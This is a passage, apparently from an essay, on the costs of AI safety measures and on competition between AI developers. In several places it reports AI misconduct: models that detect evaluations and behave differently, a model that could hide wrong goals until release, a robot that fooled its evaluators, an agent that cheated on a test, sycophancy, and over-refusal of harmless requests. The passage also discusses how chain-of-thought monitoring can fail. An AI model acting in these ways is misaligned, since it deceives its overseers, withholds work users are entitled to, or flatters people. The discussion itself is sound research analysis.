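DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by 30.91 percentage points, more than the 22.64 points the model had gained by learning to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.09 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful prompts.

The results for other models make it harder to treat lost accuracy as a trade-off for safety. With SafeChain, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost only about one point on the science questions, and its harmful answers fell modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost about eight points, yet its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

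The safety training took only about ten minutes on eight H200 processors with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain. In Leike's terms, the development tax on computing was close to zero, but the performance tax was severe. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. But their safety examples did not train the model on ordinary reasoning, much as if OpenAI had left the pretraining data out of InstructGPT's fine-tuning.

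Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combined the two kinds of training. Their method uses reinforcement learning on harmful prompts, harmless prompts and reasoning problems together. At each step it computes two gradients, which give the directions in which to change the model's weights. Call the safety gradient *g*ₛ and the reasoning gradient *g*ᵣ. If their inner product ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative, they conflict, and a small step towards safety makes reasoning worse. The method then replaces the safety gradient with

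*g̃*ₛ = *g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ

This subtracts the part of the safety step that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. If the two don't conflict, the safety gradient stays as it is.

Sun and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their proof rules out harm only to a first approximation, leaving an error that grows with the square of the step size. The measured losses are still small. Across five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, the average score went from 45.94% to 47.39% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.50% to 64.82% for one with 7 billion and from 73.35% to 73.84% for one with 14 billion. For the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, they report one general test, on which the score fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. Some individual scores changed more than the averages did. On one of the programming tests, the 7-billion-parameter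 model's score fell from 39.76% to 33.73%.

The method also made a model refuse harmless requests more often. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, false refusals rose from 4.67% to 22.33%, and to 47.67% when Sun and colleagues left harmless prompts out of the training. Such questions are rarer in ordinary use, so users would meet fewer refusals than these figures suggest. Development also took more computation than ten minutes on eight processors, so part of the performance tax became a development tax. The largest model needed 500 training steps on 1,024 processors, and the method uses another language model to grade the answers.

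*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists another remedy, which is to freeze the parameters most important for reasoning while the model undergoes safety training. It also cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better trade-off, which is surprising given how badly DirectRefusal did. The content of the examples probably matters as well as their length. Huang and colleagues suspected that examples closer to a model's own way of reasoning do less damage.

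The 2025 survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The results for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models are evidence against that inevitability, at least for average scores. But all these experiments tested training models to refuse harmful requests, which is only one part of making a model do what its developer intends. They are weak evidence about the safety tax from, say, making sure that a model has no hidden goals.

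### Safeguards around the model

A developer can add a safeguard around a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate systems that monitor users' requests and the model's replies, and block exchanges that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

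Anthropic then tried a classifier that reads the question and the answer together. It was more accurate but increased computation by 50%. To reduce this, the company split the check into two stages. A probe that needs very little computation examines every exchange, using internal activations that the model produces anyway, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a check that needs more. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports that the final system needs one fortieth of the computation that the single classifier did.

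Anthropic estimates the overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. These are the company's own figures, but they come from real traffic. They show that a developer can concentrate a safety tax on a few cases if a test that uses little compute can find most of the cases that matter.

False refusals are also concentrated among some users, who meet far more of them than the average suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its classifier wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a standard knowledge test but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a test of PhD-level science. A research chemist might therefore find the product unusable even if a secondary-school pupil never notices the classifier. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes for the same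 level of protection, so a developer can recover some of the lost usefulness by using more computing power.

A model can refuse many more harmless requests than another while offering little extra protection. *BioFirewall* (2026) compared how three Claude models respond to biological sequences, some harmless and some for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 only 6.6%, although they refused similar shares of the toxins (82.8% and 76.4%). Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of the sequences in either group, so it had no alignment tax but also offered no protection of this kind.

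Low running costs can also be misleading. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured a guardrail called ECSO, which makes up to four calls to the model for each query and uses about 1.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as running the model without a guardrail. On one Gemini model, this came to less than a tenth of a cent per query. A rival guardrail, SAGE, was cheaper in the same test, but it refused 76–100% of the harmless prompts. A company that compared only running costs would choose SAGE and could lose customers because of those refusals.

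### The price of readable reasoning

Overseers can also monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, but the model has to write that reasoning out, and every token costs money. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for the cost of keeping a model easy to monitor.

OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks, and tested each with different amounts of reasoning. It found that a small model that reasons at length can roughly match a large one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. One likely explanation is that a large model can do more of its thinking in its internal activations, where someone reading its written reasoning can't follow it.

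A developer who chooses the small model uses more inference compute and loses a little capability. OpenAI did not count users' waiting time, which might put them off more than the price. It also trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the pattern. A cheaper option is to ask the model follow-up questions about an answer it has already given. This made monitoring more effective in early experiments, and a developer would pay for it only when an answer needed a closer look.

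Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured what developers would give up by making the reasoning shorter. They trained three open models with three methods that reward brevity in different ways, which produced 15 cases to compare. To find out how faithful the reasoning was, they asked other models to predict how the trained model would answer a related question. If the predictors are right with frequency *a*₀ without the reasoning and *a*₁ with it, the faithfulness score is

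(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

For example, if reading the reasoning raises the predictors' accuracy from 60% to 72%, they have gained 30% of the possible improvement.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases. On Olmo3-7B, one method removed about 70% of the reasoning, and the score dropped from 38.4% to around 21%. If the short version solved problems equally well, a developer who kept the original length to avoid that drop would use about 3.3 times as many reasoning tokens, a tax of about 230% on Leike's measure. But on Qwen3-8B, a different method cut the reasoning by 65% and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%, so the shorter version was also more faithful and there was no tax.

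Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the score fell mainly because the trained models answered the same question less consistently, more than because their reasoning was shorter. Inconsistent models are harder to predict whatever they write. The researchers also tested monitorability more directly, by checking whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a misleading hint had changed the answer. Most of the models trained to reason briefly still mentioned the hint, though monitoring got worse when the reasoning was very heavily compressed. These models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters and were trained to be brief on mathematics problems, so the same result may not hold for a much larger system.

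### Can the tax be negative?

RLHF is the best evidence that alignment can be commercially worthwhile. Leike explains that pretrained language models are difficult to use because they are not trained to be helpful. RLHF made them more helpful, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it even without a law or an agreement with their rivals requiring it. Some writers expect more cases like this, and LessWrong's page on the *alignment tax* lists a 2024 post titled "The case for a negative alignment tax".

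InstructGPT's advantage was over raw GPT-3. A company considering a new safeguard today already has a helpful model and needs to know whether the safeguard would improve it. For example, GPT-4's second round of RLHF made the model refuse some things users wanted, and InstructGPT's popularity is not evidence that this round was good for business.

The argument is weaker still for techniques that work out of users' sight. A pre-launch test for hidden goals or a probe that reads activations does nothing to improve an ordinary conversation for the user. Users will notice such a technique only if it causes a higher price, a delay or a wrongful refusal, so the best it can achieve for them is a tax close to zero. Anthropic's classifiers suggest that this is possible, but it would remove an objection to adoption without giving anyone a reason for it.

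The developer may still benefit when the user does not. An engineer who can read why a programming agent cheated on a test is more likely to fix the fault, and a test for sycophancy might have spared OpenAI from withdrawing its GPT-4o update. The Qwen3-8B result also shows that costs can fall while oversight improves, though it is one case among 15. A technique that users never see could therefore have a negative tax for the developer if it prevents failures the developer would otherwise have to pay for.

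That condition is hard to meet for rare disasters and for harm to outsiders. A safeguard against a catastrophe that never happens appears in the accounts only as an expense, even if it prevented the catastrophe. The history of RLHF therefore gives good reason to expect companies to fix faults that their customers complain about, but little reason to expect them to adopt safeguards against failures that nobody has seen yet.

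### How the tax changes as capabilities grow

The cost of a safety technique today may be a poor guide to what safety will cost later. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt asks how much safety work a dangerous technology needs at each level of capability. Some problems are "once-and-done". After engineers invented error-correcting codes, for instance, they could protect signals against noise with very little further work. Others are ongoing, like computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. He thinks many problems are a mixture, needing a large effort to solve the main difficulty and a smaller amount of work forever after.

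Let *C* be the total investment in a technology's capabilities so far and *S*(*C*) the total safety investment it needs at that point, both in dollars. The required tax is then *S*(*C*)/*C*. If the safety problem can be solved once, *S* stops growing and the tax falls towards zero as *C* increases. If the need for safety work grows in proportion to capability investment, the tax stays constant. Cotton-Barratt expects that the tax will typically rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. As a hypothetical example, if the tax were 5% now, 60% at the peak and 10% in the long run, a world that always spent 10% would be safe at the beginning and the end but not around the peak.

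For AI, he places the peak in the period when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems that are about as good as people at research and planning have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, partly because the labs that run them have far more resources and can look for signs of trouble. By the time strongly superintelligent systems arrive, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory needed to align them. In between, AI might automate capabilities research well before safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Safety work would then fall behind just as systems became dangerous.

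Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture. It assumes that the middle period lasts long enough for people and their AI systems to learn from it. His low estimate for early systems also covers only existential risk, so those systems could still do a lot of less severe harm. He points out that the required tax depends on choices made along the way. If developers automate safety research first, the peak will be lower. AI might even help rival labs and countries agree to a high tax, if it becomes good enough at this before the peak.

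## Does competition keep developers from adopting alignment?

A developer can have a sound business reason to refuse an alignment technique even if it has no competitors. Suppose a technique costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The developer would lose $50 billion in the disaster, so the technique saves it $0.5 billion on average, half of what it costs. Society as a whole would lose $1,000 billion, so the technique is worth $10 billion to society even though the developer loses money on average by adopting it.

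In general, a developer that thinks only of itself will use a technique if

*T* ≤ Δ*p* × *L*

where *T* is the cost, Δ*p* the reduction in the chance of disaster and *L* the developer's own loss. The right-hand side is one way to work out the highest tax a developer will accept. In the example it is $0.5 billion, so the developer would change its mind if engineers halved the cost of the technique or doubled its effect, or if the developer had to bear $100 billion of the loss. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so the worse the disaster, the larger the share of the damage that falls on other people.

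### Adding a rival

Now suppose the technique lowers the chance of disaster by three percentage points, saving the developer $1.5 billion on average. A developer with no competitors would pay for the technique. But if there is a rival in the same position and only one of them uses the technique, that one launches later and loses $2 billion of business to the other. The table shows the developer's result in billions of dollars, compared with neither using the technique.

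| | Rival uses it | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses it | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Developer skips it | +2.0 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is $1.5 billion better off skipping the technique. The rival reasons the same way, so both skip it and gain nothing, although each would have gained $0.5 billion if both had used it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table counts only disasters that the developer's own system causes. If a disaster at either company cost both of them $50 billion, each would gain more if both used the technique, but each would still do better by skipping it.

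### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model of what makes an AI race more dangerous, and later work on AI races often starts from it. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

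A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because people know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

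*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
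|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The danger also depends on what teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut safety if the second team is close behind. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. A team that doesn't know even its own capability can't tell whether the race is close, so it has less to gain from cutting safety.

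These results have exceptions. If both *µ* and *e* are low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, adding teams reduces the danger, because a weak team that takes risks becomes less likely to win.

A higher *µ* always reduces the danger, since a team gains relatively little speed from cutting safety when capability decides most races. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to raise *µ*, except by directing research towards kinds of AI in which taking risks brings little advantage. They see more hope in reducing enmity between teams, for example by sharing discoveries, and in persuading teams to merge.

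*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts all the firms equally. The team that causes it loses everything, so it has no reason to treat the damage as someone else's problem. With zero enmity, every team would choose complete safety, so all the danger in the model comes from wanting to win. The developer with no competitors had nobody to beat, but most of the damage would have fallen on others. A real developer probably has both reasons to skip a technique, and what would help depends on which matters more. Merging all the teams, for example, would end the race, but most of the damage would still fall on others.

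### Races that last more than one move

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team chooses its safety level once and earns nothing until the race is over. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models the race as a series of steps. At each step, safety precautions reduce a developer's payoff, and safe developers move at speed 1 while unsafe ones move faster. The model also assumes that an unsafe developer endangers only itself, though extending the consequences to others did not change the results.

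*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds income from products sold during the race, which two developers divide in proportion to their speed. If the one that skips precautions is 50% faster, it takes 60% of the market in every round. A developer therefore has a reason to skip precautions even if it doubts that anyone will finish the race.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game to compare people with language models as players. Unsafe development earns more in every round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses all its winnings at the end. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. A company might therefore choose unsafe development early and become careful later, once it has more to lose, which a game with a single choice can't show.

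*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race can lead developers to abandon safeguards even when a mistake would be severe and irreversible. Economists who study investment under uncertainty would expect caution in that situation, because waiting is valuable. But safety testing slows a developer down, and if the developer believes that coming second would be an infinite loss, the rational choice is to remove the safeguards. This conclusion follows almost directly from assuming an infinite loss, since no finite risk can outweigh it.

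*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats losing the race as a finite loss and reaches a more hopeful conclusion about two countries. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The safety level is 1 under a moratorium and 0.85 in a race. If that means a race has a 15% chance of a disaster worth nothing to anyone, then even a country certain to win by racing can expect only 0.85. Two equally matched countries that both pause can each expect 1 − *W*/2, which is more than 0.85 whenever *W* is below 0.3. Each country would then need to trust the other's judgement of the odds, but not its good intentions. With a larger *W*, the result depends on who is ahead and how uncertain the race is.

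### When rivals can watch each other

Rivals can also restrain each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger until a firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, after which they risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

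In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Firms that "pace" advance at the speed of safety research, and firms that race go faster by 1 − *g*. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If only one firm speeds up, its profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)*α*. They summarise the danger of racing as a single rate *λ* and compare it with these two gains.

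- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra profit from racing together is worth the risk to both firms, and they race.
- If *λ* lies between the two gains, both firms would prefer to pace. They will do so if each expects the other to, but if one is determined to race, the other will race too.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, slowing down pays even against a rival that always races, so a permanent race by both firms can't last.

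In one example of the model, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. It would have preferred to slow down if its rival had done the same. In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, by contrast, skipping the technique is better even when the rival uses it. The results differ because a firm that starts racing in this model soon faces a rival that races too.

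Faster technical alignment research can make restraint easier here because a firm gives up less by waiting for it. With a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the boundaries from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so a danger of 0.9 would then be enough to rule out a permanent race.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide new models for some time before deploying them, it can build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, firms can sustain restraint only if this delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found earlier that knowing about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because their teams choose only once and can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to catch and punish a rival that speeds up. AI companies release models repeatedly and watch each other closely,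 so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis seems closer to their situation, although Armstrong and colleagues' may better fit a company that expects one decisive breakthrough.

The firms in this model care only about their profits. A danger that counts as low for them because racing is so profitable could still be far too high for everyone else.

### How much of the problem is competition?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the two reasons for haste separately. In his model, three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable as it goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. A lab that gets there earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab counts only its own share of that loss.

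Delay is valuable in the model because safety research continues in the meantime, and a year of that research reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Yet the racing labs finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%.

Gan then removes the causes one at a time. Each cause strengthens the other, so the result depends on which he removes first, and he averages over both orders. By that average, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk, and the labs' disregard for each other's losses accounts for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the contest would account for 44%.

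These percentages depend on assumptions and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, then set the strength of competition so that labs in the model would choose to do this. Other motives for speed, such as a belief that the danger is small, would therefore show up as competition. The model is more useful for comparisons. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25% but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. A lab that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

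In Gan's model, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, because each takes into account a smaller share of the total danger. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Bostrom had argued that openness leaves the leader less room to wait. Both can be right, because partial or delayed publication brings rivals closer without removing the reward for being first. Gan accepts that real releases fall short of the full, immediate publication in his ideal case.

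### The dangerous valley

An alignment technique can also affect whether a developer releases a system at all, which creates the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from releasing a system and lose 50 if the release led to a disaster. Society would gain 20 from the release and lose 1,000 in a disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Value of release to the developer | Value of release to society | What the developer does |
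|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 | −280 | Holds the system back |
| 10% | +5 | −80 | Releases it |
| 1% | +9.5 | +10 | Releases it |

A technique that cuts the risk from 30% to 10% leaves society worse off by 80, because the developer would not have released the system without it. The developer will release the system at any risk below 20%, but society benefits only if the risk is below 2%. The valley is the range between 2% and 20%, where the developer releases the system even though society loses.

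Competition widens the valley. If holding the system back would also lose the developer 4 in business to a rival, it will release at any risk below 28%. If that loss would be 6, it will release even at 30%, so the technique no longer changes its decision and only improves the result for society from −280 to −80. The argument against partial alignment therefore applies only when the developer would otherwise have waited, and it is weakest when competition is strongest.

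The example assumes that the developer knows the risk. Guest and colleagues note that a developer who underestimates it can enter the valley without realising. They also point out that a very capable system might be dangerous before release, so the same problem can arise when a developer decides whether to begin or continue training. It also arises if a modest improvement persuades regulators, or anyone else with influence over the decision, to stop objecting.

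### The risk of waiting

A developer that holds its system back doesn't make the world safer if someone else releases a worse one. Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* imagines a company, Magma, that expects to build transformative AI within a year. Magma faces "action risk", the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe, and "inaction risk", the chance that another developer's system does so while Magma waits.

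For example, suppose Magma's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Magma waits, there is a 50% chance that a less careful company releases a system with a 30% risk, so waiting carries a 15% risk. Releasing is safer if it stops the other company. But if the other company is just as likely to release either way, the world faces both risks, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 23.5%.

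In *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis*, Karnofsky hopes that systems people recognise as safe will attract most of the customers and resources, and that cautious developers can use them to speed up further research and stay ahead. This applies to systems that their developer has good reason to trust. He treats releasing a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe as a last resort, to be used only to forestall something worse. He also warns that a company may naturally be biased towards thinking that the world is better off if it acts first. This bias seriously weakens the argument from inaction risk, because every company in a race can believe that it is the careful one.

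### Do developers want to slow down?

A commenter on that analysis observed that a lab won't slow down for safety if it doesn't believe safety is a problem. Karnofsky has since made this a central objection to the usual picture of an AI race. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, he denied that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would prefer to slow down together. He thinks too many of the people building AI don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or are willing to take them.

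He imagined everyone who shares his concerns leaving the AI industry at once. Progress would slow a little from the loss of some talented people, but the remaining companies would take over the investment and welcome the reduced competition. He compared a cautious company that stays in the race to someone fighting off tigers in the wilderness, whom nobody would accuse of failing to cooperate.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the dilemma might have been real around 2019, when a few companies with worried leaders dominated the field. Karnofsky agreed that withdrawing would have had more effect then, though still a moderate one. Wiblin also suggested that company leaders might be more worried in private than in public. Karnofsky replied that he knew a fair amount about what they said in different settings and would be very surprised if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or AI developers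 in China secretly wished to slow down.

Karnofsky is well placed to know, but he is not neutral. He discloses that he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and his argument justifies Anthropic's place in the race. Later, in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon expressed support. If they meant it, more developers are in a prisoner's dilemma than Karnofsky thought. But a leader who expects no agreement to follow can endorse a slowdown without risk, so the statements are weak evidence of what these companies would give up.

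*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who see racing as the best choice, whatever the opponent does, overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook the chance that their own racing will make the opponent race. On this view, a developer or country that understood its own interests would slow down even without an agreement. Karnofsky reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because he expects rivals to carry on regardless. The disagreement is largely about how rivals respond, and the models don't settle it because their results depend on assumptions about what each rival wants and can see.

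If Karnofsky is right about even one major developer, an offer to use a technique if others do too may fail. Suppose a developer in the earlier table believes the $1 billion technique cuts its risk by only 0.1 percentage points. It expects to save only $0.05 billion, so it would prefer neither company using the technique to both using it. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it believes the danger is low enough to make racing worthwhile for everybody. A promise from its rival wouldn't change that calculation, but better evidence about the danger might.

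The remaining way to get such a developer to adopt the technique is to make it cheaper. Karnofsky argues that a leading company can put pressure on its rivals to copy its safety measures by developing ones that cost little and don't slow anyone down. His example is RLHF, which spread through the industry, though he acknowledges that some people see it as more a commercial innovation than a safety measure. But a developer that values a technique at $0.05 billion will copy it only if the cost falls by 95%, and a precaution that takes six months of testing may never become that cheap.

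## Do customers and users choose aligned systems?

A developer that doubts unaligned AI is dangerous may still pay for alignment if its customers want it. The customers would have to be able to tell an aligned system from an unaligned one, and to prefer the aligned one enough to pay more for it or leave a supplier that doesn't offer it.

### The market for lemons

"The Market for 'Lemons'", a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, describes markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, some of which are "lemons", American slang for cars that keep breaking down. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $10,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. Every owner could then gain by selling. But at a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $6,000 will sell. Those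 cars are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $6,000. If the price drops to $4,500, more of the better cars leave the market, and buyers value the average remaining car at only $3,375. At every price, buyers value the average car for sale at less than it costs, so the market collapses.

Buyers of AI have a similar problem. Suppose a business values an aligned assistant at $120 a month and an unaligned one at $80, and that they cost $90 and $60 to supply. The aligned assistant is worth $30 more than it costs and the unaligned one only $20, so it would be better for everyone if businesses bought the aligned one. If they can't tell which is which, and a share *a* of all assistants is aligned, they will pay at most

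80 + 40*a*

dollars. When half are aligned, the price is $100, and a developer earns $10 on an aligned assistant and $40 on an unaligned one. Developers therefore stop paying for alignment and *a* falls. Below a quarter, the price no longer covers the cost of an aligned assistant.

The owner of a used car usually can't change whether it is a lemon, but a developer can decide how much alignment work to do, which makes the incentive worse than in Akerlof's example. Akerlof assumed that sellers know what they are selling, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, so it partly shared its customers' ignorance of the product.

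That makes Akerlof's remedies, which include guarantees and brand names, harder to use. A developer that isn't sure how its model will behave will be reluctant to guarantee it, and a brand name only helps with faults that customers eventually notice. Economists distinguish experience goods, whose quality buyers learn by using them, from credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Alignment has some features of both. A business soon finds out whether an assistant follows ordinary instructions, but it could use a model for years without learning that the model would behave badly in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

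### What outsiders can check

Buyers do have some evidence. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, the tests it went through and its known faults. A system card can be frank and detailed, but the developer chooses most of the tests and decides what to publish. Outside organisations such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute also test some models, usually with access the developer has granted. Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors partly because they have less reason than the developer to conclude a system is ready for release.

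Public ratings are easier for buyers to use. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. The highest overall grade in the July 2025 edition was a C+, for Anthropic. But the index grades companies, mostly on their policies and practices, so a buyer choosing between two models learns little about how either will behave.

All of this evidence is weaker if models can distinguish tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) showed models transcripts from both. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones may be better at this.

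Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence that models were less likely to act covertly when they were more aware of being evaluated for alignment.

A simple calculation shows how much this could weaken the evidence a buyer gets from a test. Suppose half of all models are well aligned and always pass a certain test, and that the test catches 90% of the others. A model that passes then has a 91% probability of being well aligned. Now suppose the badly aligned models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do. The test then catches only 18% of them, and a pass raises the probability from 50% to just 55%. These figures are illustrative, and testers can make their tests more realistic or look for signs of recognition in a model's internal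 activations. But to interpret a pass, a buyer would need to know how often the model recognised the test, which is difficult even for the developer to measure.

Ordinary users depend mostly on their own impressions, which can be badly wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports experiments in which people who received advice from sycophantic chatbots, which told them they had done the right thing, often described the chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports that people mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the sycophantic chatbot as after talking to one that disagreed with them.

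### The false sense of security

Akerlof's buyers protect themselves by assuming that quality is mediocre. Guest and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, which they call the false sense of security problem, where alignment work makes people too confident. It can affect the executives and regulators who decide whether a system should be released, as well as society in general.

One cause is work that makes a system look aligned when it isn't. Guest and colleagues give the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to its evaluators. More worryingly, a capable model with the wrong goals could behave well on purpose until its developer releases it. In 2023, Guest and colleagues considered existing systems incapable of such sophisticated deception.

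People can also overestimate safeguards against misuse. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and trolls soon got it to post so much abuse that the company took it down. Even a safeguard that works may cover less than people assume. A developer might train a model to refuse advice on using viruses as weapons, and the people who approve its release might not realise that it still gives such advice on other pathogens.

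Some developers may encourage the mistake. Guest and colleagues use the term "safety-washing" for work a company does mainly to appear safer, perhaps to improve its reputation or avoid regulation. Such work can be cheaper than work that reduces risk, and it is hard to expose because the same technique often makes a product both safer and more useful.

Buyers' overconfidence doesn't reward developers for aligning their systems. In the example of the two assistants, if buyers wrongly believed that every assistant was aligned, they would pay $120 for any of them. A developer would earn $30 on an aligned assistant and $60 on an unaligned one. Skipping alignment would still earn a developer $30 more, because the price doesn't depend on whether that developer aligned its assistant.

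Specific claims about AI are more useful to buyers than general reassurance. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers state which hazards a technique addresses and whether they expect it to work on more capable systems. They also suggest that independent experts publish assessments of these claims. The group wants developers to remain able to correct mistakes, for example by offering a model through their own servers, where they can change or withdraw it.

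### Do people prefer to be told they are right?

Even if people could recognise an aligned system, they might not want it, although they say in surveys that they want honesty. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expect from AI. Experiments on sycophancy compare such answers with people's reactions to actual conversations.

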